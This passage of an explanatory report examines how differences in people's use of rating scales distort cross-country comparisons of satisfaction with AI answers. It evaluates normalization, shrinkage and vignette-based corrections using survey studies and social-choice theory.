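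The midpoint test is a useful warning, but it doesn't separate scale use from opinion. Wightman and colleagues treat group differences in the midpoint model's score as response style. But people may choose the ends of the scale because they feel strongly about the survey's subjects, which include gay rights and climate change. The test is also a poor measure of acquiescence, since a group that agrees with everything can be as far from the middle as one that disagrees with everything.

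Wightman and colleagues also reweighted the national samples so that each had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. Differences between countries hardly shrank, so these characteristics explain little of them. The reweighting would not remove the effect of a response style common throughout a country.

### Surveys of chatbot users

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025 about using chatbots for emotional support. The 1,343 who had used one this way rated their agreement with statements about the benefits, their trust in the chatbot (including its privacy), and their use of it. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

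| Country | Benefits | Trust and privacy | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 4.39 | 4.30 | 4.22 |
| US | 4.24 | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| France | 3.95 | 3.67 | 3.69 |
| Spain | 3.91 | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| Italy | 3.89 | 3.63 | 3.53 |
| Germany | 3.87 | 3.65 | 3.68 |
| Netherlands | 3.75 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

British users gave the highest ratings on all three measures and Dutch users the lowest. This pattern could reflect real enthusiasm or a general habit of agreeing (acquiescence). The gap in trust was 0.81 points, or about 20 points on a 0–100 scale. The largest gap in acquiescence that Smith and colleagues found between any two of their 55 cultural groups was 12, so acquiescence probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Extreme responding could also add to the gap, since most of the answers were positive.

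These are raw averages, and Amat-Lefort and colleagues describe no test of measurement invariance in their methods. They acknowledge that acquiescence and cultural response styles may partly confound the comparison. British and American users remained more positive after the researchers adjusted for age, education, religion and other characteristics, but these adjustments don't correct for differences in how people used the scale. Country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation left after these adjustments, so people in the same country still differed a great deal.

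The gap also coincides with language. The British and American versions were in English, while the others were translations, whose answer labels may be stronger or weaker than the English ones. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that chatbots may work better in English. If so, part of the gap would reflect a real difference in service.

The strongest predictor of positive answers was social status, which people reported by placing themselves on a ladder from 1 to 10. Users who chose 10 averaged 4.39 on the use measure, while those who chose 5 averaged 3.54. Better-off people may get more out of chatbots, or people who choose the top of one scale may also tend to choose the top of another, as seemed to happen when people who called their health excellent rated clinic visits generously. The second explanation fits the finding that the relationship was strongest near the top of the ladder and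 fairly flat below it.

A survey that did test measurement invariance shows why raw averages need caution. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025), in *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale*, compared answers to a four-item questionnaire about attitudes to AI from 511 people in Poland, 230 in the UK and 300 in the US. They tested three increasingly demanding conditions:

- Configural invariance: the same items go together in every country.
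- Metric invariance: a given change in attitude moves the answer to each item by the same amount in every country.
- Scalar invariance: people with the same attitude give the same answer to each item, whichever country they live in.

The questionnaire met the condition for configural invariance and, once the researchers allowed one item to differ between the countries, for metric invariance. It did not meet the condition for scalar invariance, which is required for comparing national averages. The Polish and British averages could therefore differ because people answer particular items differently, even if their attitudes are the same.

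Passing the test would not have ruled out differences in scale use either. The test detects an item that is out of line with the others, but a shift that affects every item equally looks like a real difference in attitude. If Polish respondents were half a point less inclined to agree with any statement, they could appear to have a less positive view of AI. All four items are favourable to AI, such as "I believe that AI will improve my life", so there are no unfavourable statements to reveal a general habit of agreeing.

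*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) checks for response styles more directly. It compares groups on the average of each participant's 36 ratings and on the share of those ratings that were 1s or 5s. These measures don't fully isolate scale use, because groups that perceive the music differently could also differ on both.

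## What does normalizing each rater's scores remove?

Per-rater normalization rescales each person's ratings using only their own ratings. It is the simplest way to deal with generous and strict raters because it needs no extra questions. It removes differences in scale use, but it also removes real differences in satisfaction.

Three versions are common. Suppose someone rates three answers 70, 80 and 90.

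- Mean-centring subtracts the person's average from each rating, which gives −10, 0 and +10.
- Z-scoring does the same and then divides by the standard deviation of the person's ratings (here about 8), which gives −1.2, 0 and +1.2.
- Range scaling sets the person's lowest rating to 0 and their highest to 1, which gives 0, 0.5 and 1.

*QoNext* (2025) z-scored 15,768 ratings that Chinese and English speakers gave to AI answers, to eliminate "individual scaling bias". *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on evaluating AI edits to images, replaced each score from 1 to 5 with its percentile among the same annotator's scores. A 4 then counts for more from an annotator who rarely goes above 3 than from one who often gives 4s. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) instead let people choose their own scales for rating simulated robots, and published the raw ratings with a warning about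 comparing them directly across annotators. Keeping the raw ratings is wise because nobody can recover them from the normalized ones alone.

### Why ratings can't separate scale use from satisfaction

Take a person whose ratings follow the straight-line model without error, r = a + b·u. Choose any number c and any positive number k, and imagine a second person with:

- satisfaction u* = c + k·u
- stretcher b* = b/k
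- shifter a* = a − b·c/k

The second person's rating of any answer is:

a* + b*·u* = (a − b·c/k) + (b/k)·(c + k·u) = a + b·u

The two people give identical ratings, however many answers they rate. If c = −20 and k = 1, the second person is 20 points less satisfied with every answer, but a higher shifter hides this. If c = −60 and k = 2, the second person's satisfaction is always twice as far from 60, but a stretcher half as large hides that too. We can't distinguish a high shifter from high satisfaction, or a large stretcher from strong feelings, from ratings alone. Setting the population's average shifter to 0 and average stretcher to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because groups can still differ.

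The same model shows what normalization removes. Write ū for the person's average satisfaction with the answers they rated, and s for the standard deviation of that satisfaction. Their average rating is a + b·ū and the standard deviation of their ratings is b·s, so each z-score is:

z = (a + b·u − a − b·ū) / (b·s) = (u − ū) / s

As intended, normalizing removes the differences that come from raters shifting or stretching their scores. But it also gives every rater's z-scores an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who loved nearly every answer gets the same average as someone who hated nearly all of them, and someone who cared a lot about the differences between answers gets the same standard deviation as someone who barely noticed them.

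| Method | What is left, without error | Scale use removed | Real differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | b·(u − ū) | Shifter | Average satisfaction |
| Z-scoring | (u − ū) / s | Shifter and stretcher | Average satisfaction and strength of feeling |
| Range scaling | (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u) | Shifter and stretcher | Average satisfaction and strength of feeling |

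Benjamin and colleagues make the same criticism of standardizing each person's survey answers, which they say confounds scale use with true differences in what people report. They also discuss "fixed effects", a form of mean-centring that economists often use when the same people answer a survey several times. It accounts for stable shifters but not for differences in stretchers or changes in scale use over time.

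When ratings contain random error, z-scoring doesn't even remove stretchers completely. Suppose two people each have a satisfaction of 70 with half the answers they see and 50 with the rest, and every rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the first person has a stretcher of 1, their z-scores are on average 1.41 higher for the better answers than for the worse ones. If the second has a stretcher of 0.4, the gap is only 0.74, because error makes up most of the spread in their ratings. The second person therefore has about half as much influence as the first, although both are equally satisfied with the answers.

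Normalization can also penalize good answers when raters see different answers. If someone sees only excellent answers and rates them all between 85 and 95, mean-centring makes about half of them look below average. Random assignment reduces this problem, but with five or ten ratings per person, each rater's average still depends heavily on which answers they happened to get. In PRISM, random assignment covers only the opening message of each conversation.

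Normalization can still be useful for comparing answers. *QoNext* gave its raters randomized sets of answers that varied in quality and speed, and z-scores are a reasonable way to see which conditions they preferred. But a developer who wanted to know whether Chinese or English speakers were more satisfied overall would need the raw ratings.

### The two assistants again

In the earlier example, group A prefers assistant X, group B prefers assistant Y, and B's members use only a narrow range of the scale. The table shows what each method does to their ratings.

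| | A, X | A, Y | B, X | B, Y | Average, X | Average, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 70 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Ratings | 70 | 60 | 56 | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| Mean-centred | +5 | −5 | −4 | +4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Z-scores | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Range-scaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mean-centring leaves X ahead by 1 point, because a shifter's offset already cancels out when everyone rates both assistants. The other two methods produce a tie, which improves on the raw ratings' wrong ranking but doesn't show that Y is better.

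Z-scoring removes the information that would break the tie. B gains 20 points from having Y instead of X, while A loses only 10, but after z-scoring the two groups' preferences are the same size. Z-scoring also hides B's lower average satisfaction. Across the two assistants, A's true average is 65 and B's is 50. The raw ratings averaged 65 and 60, which understated the gap but still showed that B was less satisfied, while the z-scores show no gap.

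When people rate just two assistants, z-scoring keeps only which one each person prefers, so each person's ratings count as one vote. Assistant X therefore wins whenever group A makes up more than half of users. With raw ratings, the developer chooses the wrong assistant when group A's share is between 44% and 67%. Z-scoring narrows that range to 50–67%.

If people rate more than two assistants, normalized scores record how strongly each person prefers one to another, but only relative to the other assistants that person rated. This can have strange effects, for example if both groups also rate a third assistant, V, and like it least.

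| Satisfaction with V | Average range-scaled score, X | Average range-scaled score, Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in A, 30 in B | 0.67 | 0.90 | Y |
| 50 in A, 0 in B | 0.83 | 0.75 | X |

Each person's satisfaction with X and with Y is the same in both rows, and nobody would choose V in either. But A's preference for X over Y covers half of A's range if A finds V only slightly worse than Y, and only a fifth if A finds V terrible. Z-scores give the same reversal. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the economist Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951 that adding or dropping options nobody wants can change the result of range scaling. A developer could therefore change which of two good models wins by including a different bad model in the test.

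### Did Japanese listeners hear more, or rate higher?

*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* shows how easy it is to read too much into normalized scores. The study surveyed 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan. They listened to short clips that an AI model had generated from the prompts "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty", and rated from 1 to 5 how well twelve words for tastes, emotions and temperature described the clips.

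Japanese participants gave higher ratings overall, averaging 2.69 compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. The researchers measured the size of the difference between countries with partial η², which is the variation linked to an effect divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It fell from 0.069 to below 0.001 after they z-scored each person's 36 ratings. They concluded that most of the difference in overall ratings came from scale use.

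But z-scoring would have removed the country effect whatever its cause. It sets each person's average to 0, so each country's average is also about 0. The effect would have disappeared even if Japanese listeners had really heard more sweetness, sadness and warmth in the clips. The effect of listening experience, which had been clearly significant, disappeared in the same step. The study's methods section states that z-scoring removes differences in level "by design", but its discussion still presents the disappearance of the country effect as evidence about scale use.

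The study's measure of acquiescence is just each person's average rating, so using it to explain why Japanese participants gave higher ratings is circular.

The raw ratings contain some better evidence for scale use. Japanese participants gave higher ratings to both positive and negative emotions, and it would be odd if the same music sounded both happier and sadder to them. They also chose 1 or 5 for only 26% of their ratings, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy. Most ratings in this study were low, so a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would raise the average by turning 1s into 2s. Surveys on other subjects have found the same habit in Japan. Scale use is a likely explanation, although Japanese listeners may also have found the clips more ambiguous and heard a little of each emotion.

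After z-scoring, countries still differed in which words they rated highly (partial η² of 0.028, compared with 0.026 before) and in how those words matched the four prompts (0.018, compared with 0.016). A shift in all of a person's ratings can't produce these patterns, because it changes every word's rating equally. The patterns could still partly reflect language, since participants answered in their own. If Spanish speakers use their word for "bitter" more readily than Japanese speakers use theirs, z-scoring wouldn't remove that difference.

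Raters in Italy scored rougher-sounding clips as more sour (a correlation of 0.36) but not noticeably more bitter (0.07). Raters in Argentina showed the reverse (0.07 for sour and 0.40 for bitter), and raters in Japan scored rougher clips higher on both (0.30 and 0.29). A general readiness to use the word "bitter" wouldn't explain these correlations, because it would raise bitterness ratings for smooth and rough clips alike. People in the three countries do seem to have described similar sounds differently, though the remaining effects are small.

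Normalized satisfaction ratings could likewise show, for example, that people without a lawyer care more about an answer's tone and less about its legal detail than other users do. But they could not show whether people without a lawyer are less satisfied overall.

### Predicting each rater's scores

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), is more sophisticated than z-scoring and has a different purpose. It leaves each person's ratings as they are and adjusts a reward model's predictions to match them. Its starting point is the straight line that Raj fitted for each rater to compare demographic groups: rating = offset + slope·R, where R is the reward model's score for an answer. PEBS then moves each person's offset and slope towards the population average, by an amount that depends on how reliable the person's own line is. This step is called shrinkage. For the slope, the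 formula is:

adjusted slope = w·(own slope) + (1 − w)·(average slope), where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much slopes really vary between people, and V is the uncertainty in this person's own slope, which falls as they give more ratings. PEBS adjusts the offset in the same way. With Raj's estimates for PRISM, the weight on a person's own offset is about 0.5 after five ratings and 0.8 after twenty. If someone's first five ratings suggest an offset 20 points above average, PEBS uses an offset about 10 points above average. If twenty ratings suggest the same 20 points, it uses about 16.

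Raj tested the method by predicting ratings left out when fitting the lines. With one line for everyone, the typical error (root mean square) was 25.5 points out of 100. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.58% lower than with a single line. The improvement was 7.55% when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when the test ratings came from a conversation not used for fitting. PEBS also reduced error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings.

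These gains are modest and come mostly from the offset. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error on PRISM by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slope. Raj reports that much of the gain appears even after shuffling the reward model's scores, which makes them useless for telling good answers from bad. PEBS therefore mainly estimates whether a person tends to give high or low ratings, whatever the reason.

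With PEBS, the reward model still picked the answer that the person preferred in 68.34% of pairs. The adjustment is a line with a positive slope, so it cannot change the order of the answers. It can still affect training methods that use the size of the difference between scores. A standard measure of how well the model predicts people's choices, which penalizes misplaced confidence, improved by 5.7% with PEBS, though a minority of unusual raters accounted for most of that improvement.

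Shrinkage is especially useful when people give few ratings. PEBS beat the single line once each person had given about five ratings, while separate lines without shrinkage needed about twenty just to match the single line. With three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than the single line, so Raj recommends waiting until a rater has given five before using PEBS.

However, PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It pulls each rater's estimated offset towards the average, most strongly for those who have given few ratings. This helps most people but can hurt those who really are unusual. If someone's true offset is 30 points above average, PEBS will typically estimate it at about 15 points above after five ratings. Raj warns that people from underrepresented groups may be more likely to have given few ratings, and recommends checking how the method affects them.

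Raj describes these offsets and slopes as differences in how people use the scale, separate from disagreements about content. The straight-line model shows why they can't be separated so easily. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on the reward model's score as u = m + k·R, where m is how satisfied they are with an answer that scores zero and k is how closely their tastes follow the model's. Their rating is then:

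r = a + b·u = (a + b·m) + (b·k)·R

The offset combines a person's shifter with their satisfaction, and the slope combines their stretcher with their tastes. For example, a slope of 13 could come from a stretcher of 1.3 and satisfaction that rises by 10 points for each point of reward, or from a stretcher of 0.65 and satisfaction that rises by 20. Someone whose tastes are unrelated to the reward model's scores has a slope near zero, even if they use the whole scale.

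Raj reports that the variation in slopes on PRISM comes mostly from differences in what people value, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6. This is good evidence that the differences aren't just random error. But a stable habit of stretching the scale would also count as signal, so we can't tell from the ratio how much of the variation comes from values rather than scale use. P-GenRM, which groups people by learned types of preference, predicted ratings better than PEBS in the strictest comparison, reducing the error by 8.13% compared with 5.88%. We would expect this if tastes account for an important part of the variation.

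PEBS is therefore a sensible way to predict what a particular person will say. But a developer who treated the offset as bias and subtracted it would make the same mistake as with z-scores. If a group's offsets are low because an assistant serves the group badly, subtracting them would hide the problem.

### An equal say

The best argument for normalization is that it can give people equal influence, even if it can't measure their satisfaction. The philosophers Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three reasons for putting people's preferences on a common scale:

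- It shows how strong their preferences really are compared with each other's.
- It is a fair way to make decisions, even if some people really do have stronger preferences.
- It is a practical way to reach an agreement when there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger.

The non-identification argument undermines only the first reason. A developer could still normalize ratings so that people who use the whole scale don't have more influence than those who stay near the middle, just as a town can give each resident one vote without assuming that they all care equally about the result. The developer could then defend the choice of model as fair, but could not report the normalized averages as levels of satisfaction.

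Whether a developer should settle for this depends partly on how far comparisons between people are possible. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that they have no scientific basis, because nobody can see into another person's mind. Most economists came to agree, and tried to judge what was best for society using only each person's own ranking of the options. Arrow then proved that this leads to an impossibility when there are at least three options. No rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three mild conditions:

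- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person always gets their way.
- The group's choice among some options depends only on how people rank those options.

Sen (1999) explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough to escape Arrow's impossibility result if each person's preferences are measured on their own scale. Knowing who is better off than whom is enough, even without knowing by how much. Votes can't provide this information, and neither can z-scores, since they don't compare how well off different people are.

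Sen also argues that comparisons can be useful without being exact, which he calls partial comparability. We can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, although nobody can say exactly how much anyone gained or lost. In the example of the two assistants, suppose a developer knows that A's stretcher is 1 but only that B's is between 0.3 and 0.7. B's ratings put Y 8 points ahead, so B's true gain from Y is between 11 and 27 points. A's true loss is 10, so Y is better on average anywhere in that range. Z-scoring would produce a tie instead. The developer would need some evidence from outside the ratings to know the range, but wouldn't need a precise correction.

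Without such evidence, a rule that gives people equal influence is more attractive. The best-known one comes from *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999). It sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then adds up everyone's scores. The options in between get their scores from choices involving risk. For example, an option scores 0.7 if the person finds it exactly as good as a 70% chance of their best option and a 30% chance of their worst. Averaging range-scaled ratings follows the same rule if people's ratings are spaced like these scores.

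Dhillon and Mertens show that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. They mainly relax the condition that only people's rankings of the available options matter. This lets strength of preference count, but it also lets the score of an unpopular assistant such as V affect the choice between X and Y. Karni and Weymark list six earlier derivations of the rule from various sets of axioms and add their own, so the rule has a theoretical basis as well as being convenient.

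Sen objected in 1970 that other rules for giving people an equal say look just as fair as range scaling, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their scores add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some rules come closer than others to giving equal influence, and they tentatively prefer equalizing the variance of everyone's scores, as z-scoring does. Range scaling uses only the highest and lowest scores, so it gives more influence to people who put every option at one end of the scale or the other.

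Suppose one person rates five answers 0 and five answers 100, while another rates one answer 0, one 100, four 45 and four 55. After range scaling, the first person's gap between good and bad answers is still ten times as large as the second person's usual gap between a 55 and a 45. Z-scoring reduces this to between four and five times. Since extreme responding is more common in some countries than others, z-scoring is probably fairer for international ratings, although it doesn't make every comparison count equally.

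Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly study how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and they mention the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. That objection doesn't apply to raters, who are people and can be treated unfairly. The case for an equal say is therefore stronger for raters than for moral theories.

### Exaggerated scores

Normalization also offers some protection against people who exaggerate. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, points out that if a rule gives each item to whoever reports the highest value for it, someone can get everything by reporting enormous values for every item. Normalization prevents this because multiplying all of one's scores by ten doesn't change the normalized scores.

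Normalizing doesn't stop raters from exaggerating particular differences. Suppose someone's honest ratings of three models are 100, 90 and 0. By rating them 100, 0 and 0 instead, they increase the range-scaled gap between their favourite and their second choice from 0.1 to 1. The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalization that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying, unless it lets one person decide.

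Paid raters usually have little reason to exaggerate in this way, since they don't care which model a company chooses. Ordinary users might have one, for example if they are attached to an older model that a company plans to withdraw. Most differences in scale use that survey researchers have found come from habit, not attempts to gain influence, so guarding against exaggeration is a secondary reason to normalize.

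### Equal influence and unequal need

Giving everyone the same influence ignores that some people have more at stake. Suppose one user needs to know the deadline for contesting her eviction, and another wants help with a pub quiz. If both compare the same two assistants, z-scoring gives their preferences equal weight, although the first user could lose her home. *Fair Utilitarianism* observes that economists have criticized scores scaled from 0 to 1 almost as often as they have used them.

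*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses an extreme case from Pearce (2021). Five children face a choice between two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale each child's preferences using only these two options, x scores 1 for four children and y scores 1 for one child, so x wins 4 to 1.

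Peitler and Schlag show that the result can change if we also include unavailable options, such as ones in which one of the other children dies. Losing one toy hardly matters compared with dying. If it lowers a child's score by 0.001, y scores 0.999 for each of the four children and 1 for the fifth, a total of 4.996, while x scores 4. The rule still gives everyone a range from 0 to 1, but the scores can now reflect that a particular choice matters more to some people than to others.

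A developer could similarly normalize over a wide range of answers, including very good and very bad ones, rather than only answers from the models under comparison. In the example of the two assistants, suppose each group's satisfaction with this wider set runs from 0 to 100. A's ratings then run from 0 to 100, and B's from 40 to 80. Range scaling turns B's ratings of 56 for X and 64 for Y into 0.4 and 0.6, which match B's actual satisfaction exactly, and Y has the higher average, 0.60 to X's 0.55. B's lower average satisfaction with the two assistants is also visible again.

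This works only because the two groups are equally satisfied with the best answers they have seen, and equally dissatisfied with the worst. Suppose B has never seen a very good answer, perhaps because the models work poorly in its language, so its satisfaction runs only from 20 to 60. Its ratings then run from 48 to 64, and range scaling turns its ratings of X and Y into 0.5 and 1. Y appears perfect for B, although B's true satisfaction with it is only 60. Range scaling treats the best answer a group has seen as if it were as good as the best anyone has seen, so it overstates satisfaction most among the people whom AI systems serve worst.

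## Can vignettes and calibration questions put ratings on a common scale?

To compare two groups without range scaling's mistake, a developer needs something that really is the same for both. If everyone rates the same item and perceives it the same way, differences between their ratings come from how they use the scale. The developer can then remove those differences from their other ratings.

### Anchoring vignettes

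In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) applied this idea to surveys with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Respondents in China and Mexico rated their own influence over the government, then that of several people who had the same problem but different amounts of influence. One vignette, from the documentation of the pilot survey dataset *mexchn*, describes Alison, who has no clean drinking water. She and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks certain to win.

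The simplest correction replaces a person's self-rating with its position among their vignette ratings. In the invented example below, two respondents rate themselves and two vignettes from 1 (no influence) to 5.

| | Own influence | Low-influence vignette | High-influence vignette | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in China | 3 | 3 | 5 | Level with the low vignette |
| Respondent in Mexico | 2 | 1 | 4 | Between the two vignettes |

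The respondent in China gave the higher raw rating, but the respondent in Mexico ranks higher once each rating is placed relative to the vignettes. The real data showed a similar reversal. Self-ratings of eyesight can also be checked against a physical test. People in China rated their sight better than people in Slovakia rated theirs, but the Slovakians did substantially better on an eye chart. Correcting the ratings with vignettes put the two groups in the same order as the chart did.

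This recoding uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't assume that the steps on the scale are equal. But it is coarse, because everyone who rates themselves above the top vignette gets the same position. It also works less well when people rate vignettes equally or in an unexpected order. Only about 35% of respondents put the five political vignettes in the intended order, even when ties count as correct.

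King and colleagues also developed a statistical model, which costs less because only some respondents need to rate the vignettes. It assumes that satisfaction, or whatever the question asks about, is a continuous quantity, and that people choose an answer by comparing it with a set of cut-offs:

- own satisfaction: u = β·x + error
- satisfaction of the person in a vignette: v = θ + error
- cut-offs: τ₁ = γ₁·x, and each later one is τⱼ = τⱼ₋₁ + exp(γⱼ·x)

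Here x lists the respondent's characteristics, such as country, age and health, and β and γ are the weights on them. The exponential is always positive, which keeps the cut-offs in order. A person chooses answer j when the satisfaction they are rating falls between τⱼ₋₁ and τⱼ.

Suppose a Dane and an Italian both have a satisfaction of 0.5, but the Dane's cut-off for "satisfied" is 0.2 and the Italian's is 0.8. The Dane answers "satisfied" and the Italian doesn't. From these answers alone, we can't tell whether the Italian is less satisfied or has a higher cut-off. Now both rate a vignette whose satisfaction level, θ, is 0.6, and again only the Dane answers "satisfied". Since θ is the same for everyone in the model, the disagreement must come from the cut-offs.

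These cut-offs, which researchers call person-specific, depend only on the characteristics in x. Two people with the same characteristics in x get the same cut-offs, even if they use the scale differently.

Both the recoding and the model make two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way when rating the vignettes as when rating their own satisfaction. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of satisfaction in a given vignette, apart from random error.

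### Danes and Italians

Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2011), in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?*, applied the model to 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. More than 90% of the Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with just over 60% of the Italians. Respondents also rated two hypothetical people:

- John is 63 and a widower. His children and grandchildren visit regularly, but he has little spare money and has had to stop work because of heart problems.
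- Carry is 72 and a widow. She owns her house, has about €1,100 a month after tax, plays bridge with friends and goes on holiday, but has painful arthritis.

Danes also rated these lives more favourably. Over 20% of Danes called John satisfied or very satisfied, compared with under 10% of respondents in Italy and France. For Carry, the figure was nearly 80% in Denmark, under 40% in France, and between 50% and 60% in the other countries.

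Denmark ranked first in satisfaction and Italy last when the same cut-offs were used for everyone. With cut-offs estimated from the vignettes, Danes were no longer significantly more satisfied than Italians. The Netherlands came first, Sweden and France also moved above Denmark, and the Czech Republic came last. These rankings compare people of similar age, health, income and family circumstances, so the average Dane may still be more satisfied than the average Italian.

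Correcting the ranking raised its correlation with the countries' ranking on the Human Development Index from 0.58 to 0.90. The index combines income, education and life expectancy. Angelini and colleagues find this encouraging, but there are only ten countries, and the index measures living conditions, not how people feel about them. If Danes really are more content than their conditions would suggest, a corrected ranking that matches the index has removed a real difference.

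### Does everyone see the same John?

Angelini and colleagues tested vignette equivalence in two main ways. In every country, at least 89% of respondents ranked the two vignettes in the same order as the pooled sample, with Carry more satisfied than John. The estimated differences between countries barely changed when the researchers analysed Protestant, Catholic and formerly communist countries separately.

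Both tests are easy to pass. Even if Italians thought both lives were much worse than Danes did, they would still rank Carry above John. The separate analyses can't compare Danes with Italians, because Denmark and Italy are in different groups.

Response consistency means that people rate themselves by the same standard they use for others, so someone whose life is like that of John, a vignette character, should give himself and John the same rating. Angelini and colleagues tested this by comparing the two ratings among respondents who resembled John. As they limited the sample to closer matches, the correlation between the ratings rose from 0.09 to 0.80. However, very few people remained by then, and a high correlation doesn't show that the ratings are equal. If everyone rated himself one step above John, the correlation would still be perfect. A stronger kind of test compares ratings with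 something researchers can count. Angelini and colleagues cite a study by van Soest and colleagues in which a vignette correction brought people's ratings of their drinking closer to the number of drinks they reported.

Benjamin and colleagues report two objections to vignettes from the economist Angus Deaton. People may be unable to imagine a life very different from their own, and they may differ in their empathy for the person described. They may also fill in missing details from their own lives. John's vignette doesn't mention the quality of his hospital or whether his neighbours are better off. A Dane who imagines John with a Danish pension and hospital may give him a favourable rating because the imagined life is better, not because the Dane is a generous rater. The correction would then lower Danish ratings too far, and the tie between Danes and Italians could be false.

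Angelini and colleagues reply that respondents in the Czech Republic called John satisfied about twice as often as respondents in Sweden, which has a more generous welfare state. This counts against the idea that people simply imagine John with their own country's services. But the result also fits another failure of vignette equivalence, since a pensioner who can make ends meet may seem fairly well off to a Czech respondent and rather unlucky to a Swede.

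### Rating a grey circle

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by adding questions unrelated to anyone's life. They define a calibration question as any question designed to have the same true answer for everyone. The American online workers in their study answered 18 of them. Nine were visual questions about how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is, or how large a region of an invented continent is. The other nine were vignettes on fairly narrow subjects, such as memory and access to information, with a low, a middle and a high version for each subject.

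To estimate how someone uses the scale, the researchers compared that person's 18 ratings with the average rating each question received. They fitted a straight line:

person's rating = a + b × average rating

The slope b is the person's stretcher, and the height of the line near the centre of the scale gives the shifter. The estimates apply to life satisfaction only if people who rate circles high also tend to rate their lives high for the same reason. There is some evidence for this, but it is weak, with a correlation of 0.12 between a person's average rating of the visual questions and their average rating of their own well-being.

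The correlation for the vignettes was 0.39. People may use the scale more similarly when both questions are about life, or they may be reading their own lives into the vignettes, as Deaton feared. The instructions did tell them to imagine that everything else in their life stayed the same. Questions about other people's lives gave similar correlations, so the researchers suspect that people fill in missing details to much the same extent either way.

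In a longer survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use came from habits that carried over from one topic to another. The rest was specific to the topic, so visual calibration questions alone can't fully correct ratings of life satisfaction or of AI answers.

Most people's stretchers are fairly stable. Among 2,472 people who answered the original 18 questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89% of the variation in stretchers was persistent, compared with 55% for shifters. A developer might therefore reuse an estimate of someone's stretcher for a while, but would need to measure their shifter more often.

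Vignette researchers have mostly studied differences between groups rather than within them, as *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* points out. In Benjamin and colleagues' sample, most of the variation was within groups. Age, income, education, religion and other characteristics together explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers. Some gaps between groups were still large enough to matter. Other things being equal, people who attended religious services most often had shifters about 3 points higher than people who never went. College graduates had shifters about 1 point higher than non-graduates, although surveys of agreement usually find that less educated people agree more.

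### Which findings changed?

Adjusting for scale use made little difference to the relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income, marriage and unemployment, but it mattered more for freedom from anxiety. This is because many groups gave similar ratings to calibration questions that averaged about 70, close to the average for life satisfaction. Their ratings diverged on questions that averaged about 55, close to the average for freedom from anxiety. If AI ratings behave the same way, ratings of mediocre answers need more correction than ratings of well-liked ones.

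The adjustment changed measured inequality in well-being most. The variance of each of the four main well-being measures fell by more than half. About four-fifths of that reduction came from removing random error and only a fifth from removing differences in scale use.

To test the adjustment, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 100 and to give their height in feet and inches. If the adjustment worked perfectly and nothing else interfered, a standardized measure of the link between the two would be 1. After the adjustment, it rose from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. Part of the improvement probably comes from removing random error from the spread of the ratings, which raises this measure even if everyone uses the scale the same way.

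### Why not correct each person?

With a shifter and a stretcher for every respondent, it is tempting to correct each rating separately:

corrected rating = 60 + (rating − 60 − shifter) / stretcher

The 60 is roughly the centre of the scale in this sample. The formula works if the shifter and stretcher are exact, but even with 18 questions, the typical standard error was about 4 points for a shifter and 0.27 for a stretcher.

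Suppose someone with no shifter and a stretcher of 0.7 has a satisfaction of 80 and gives a rating of 74. If the researchers estimate the stretcher one standard error too high, at 0.97, the corrected rating is 74. If they estimate it one standard error too low, at 0.43, the corrected rating is 93. If they estimate it two standard errors too low, at 0.16, the corrected rating is about 148, which is off the scale.

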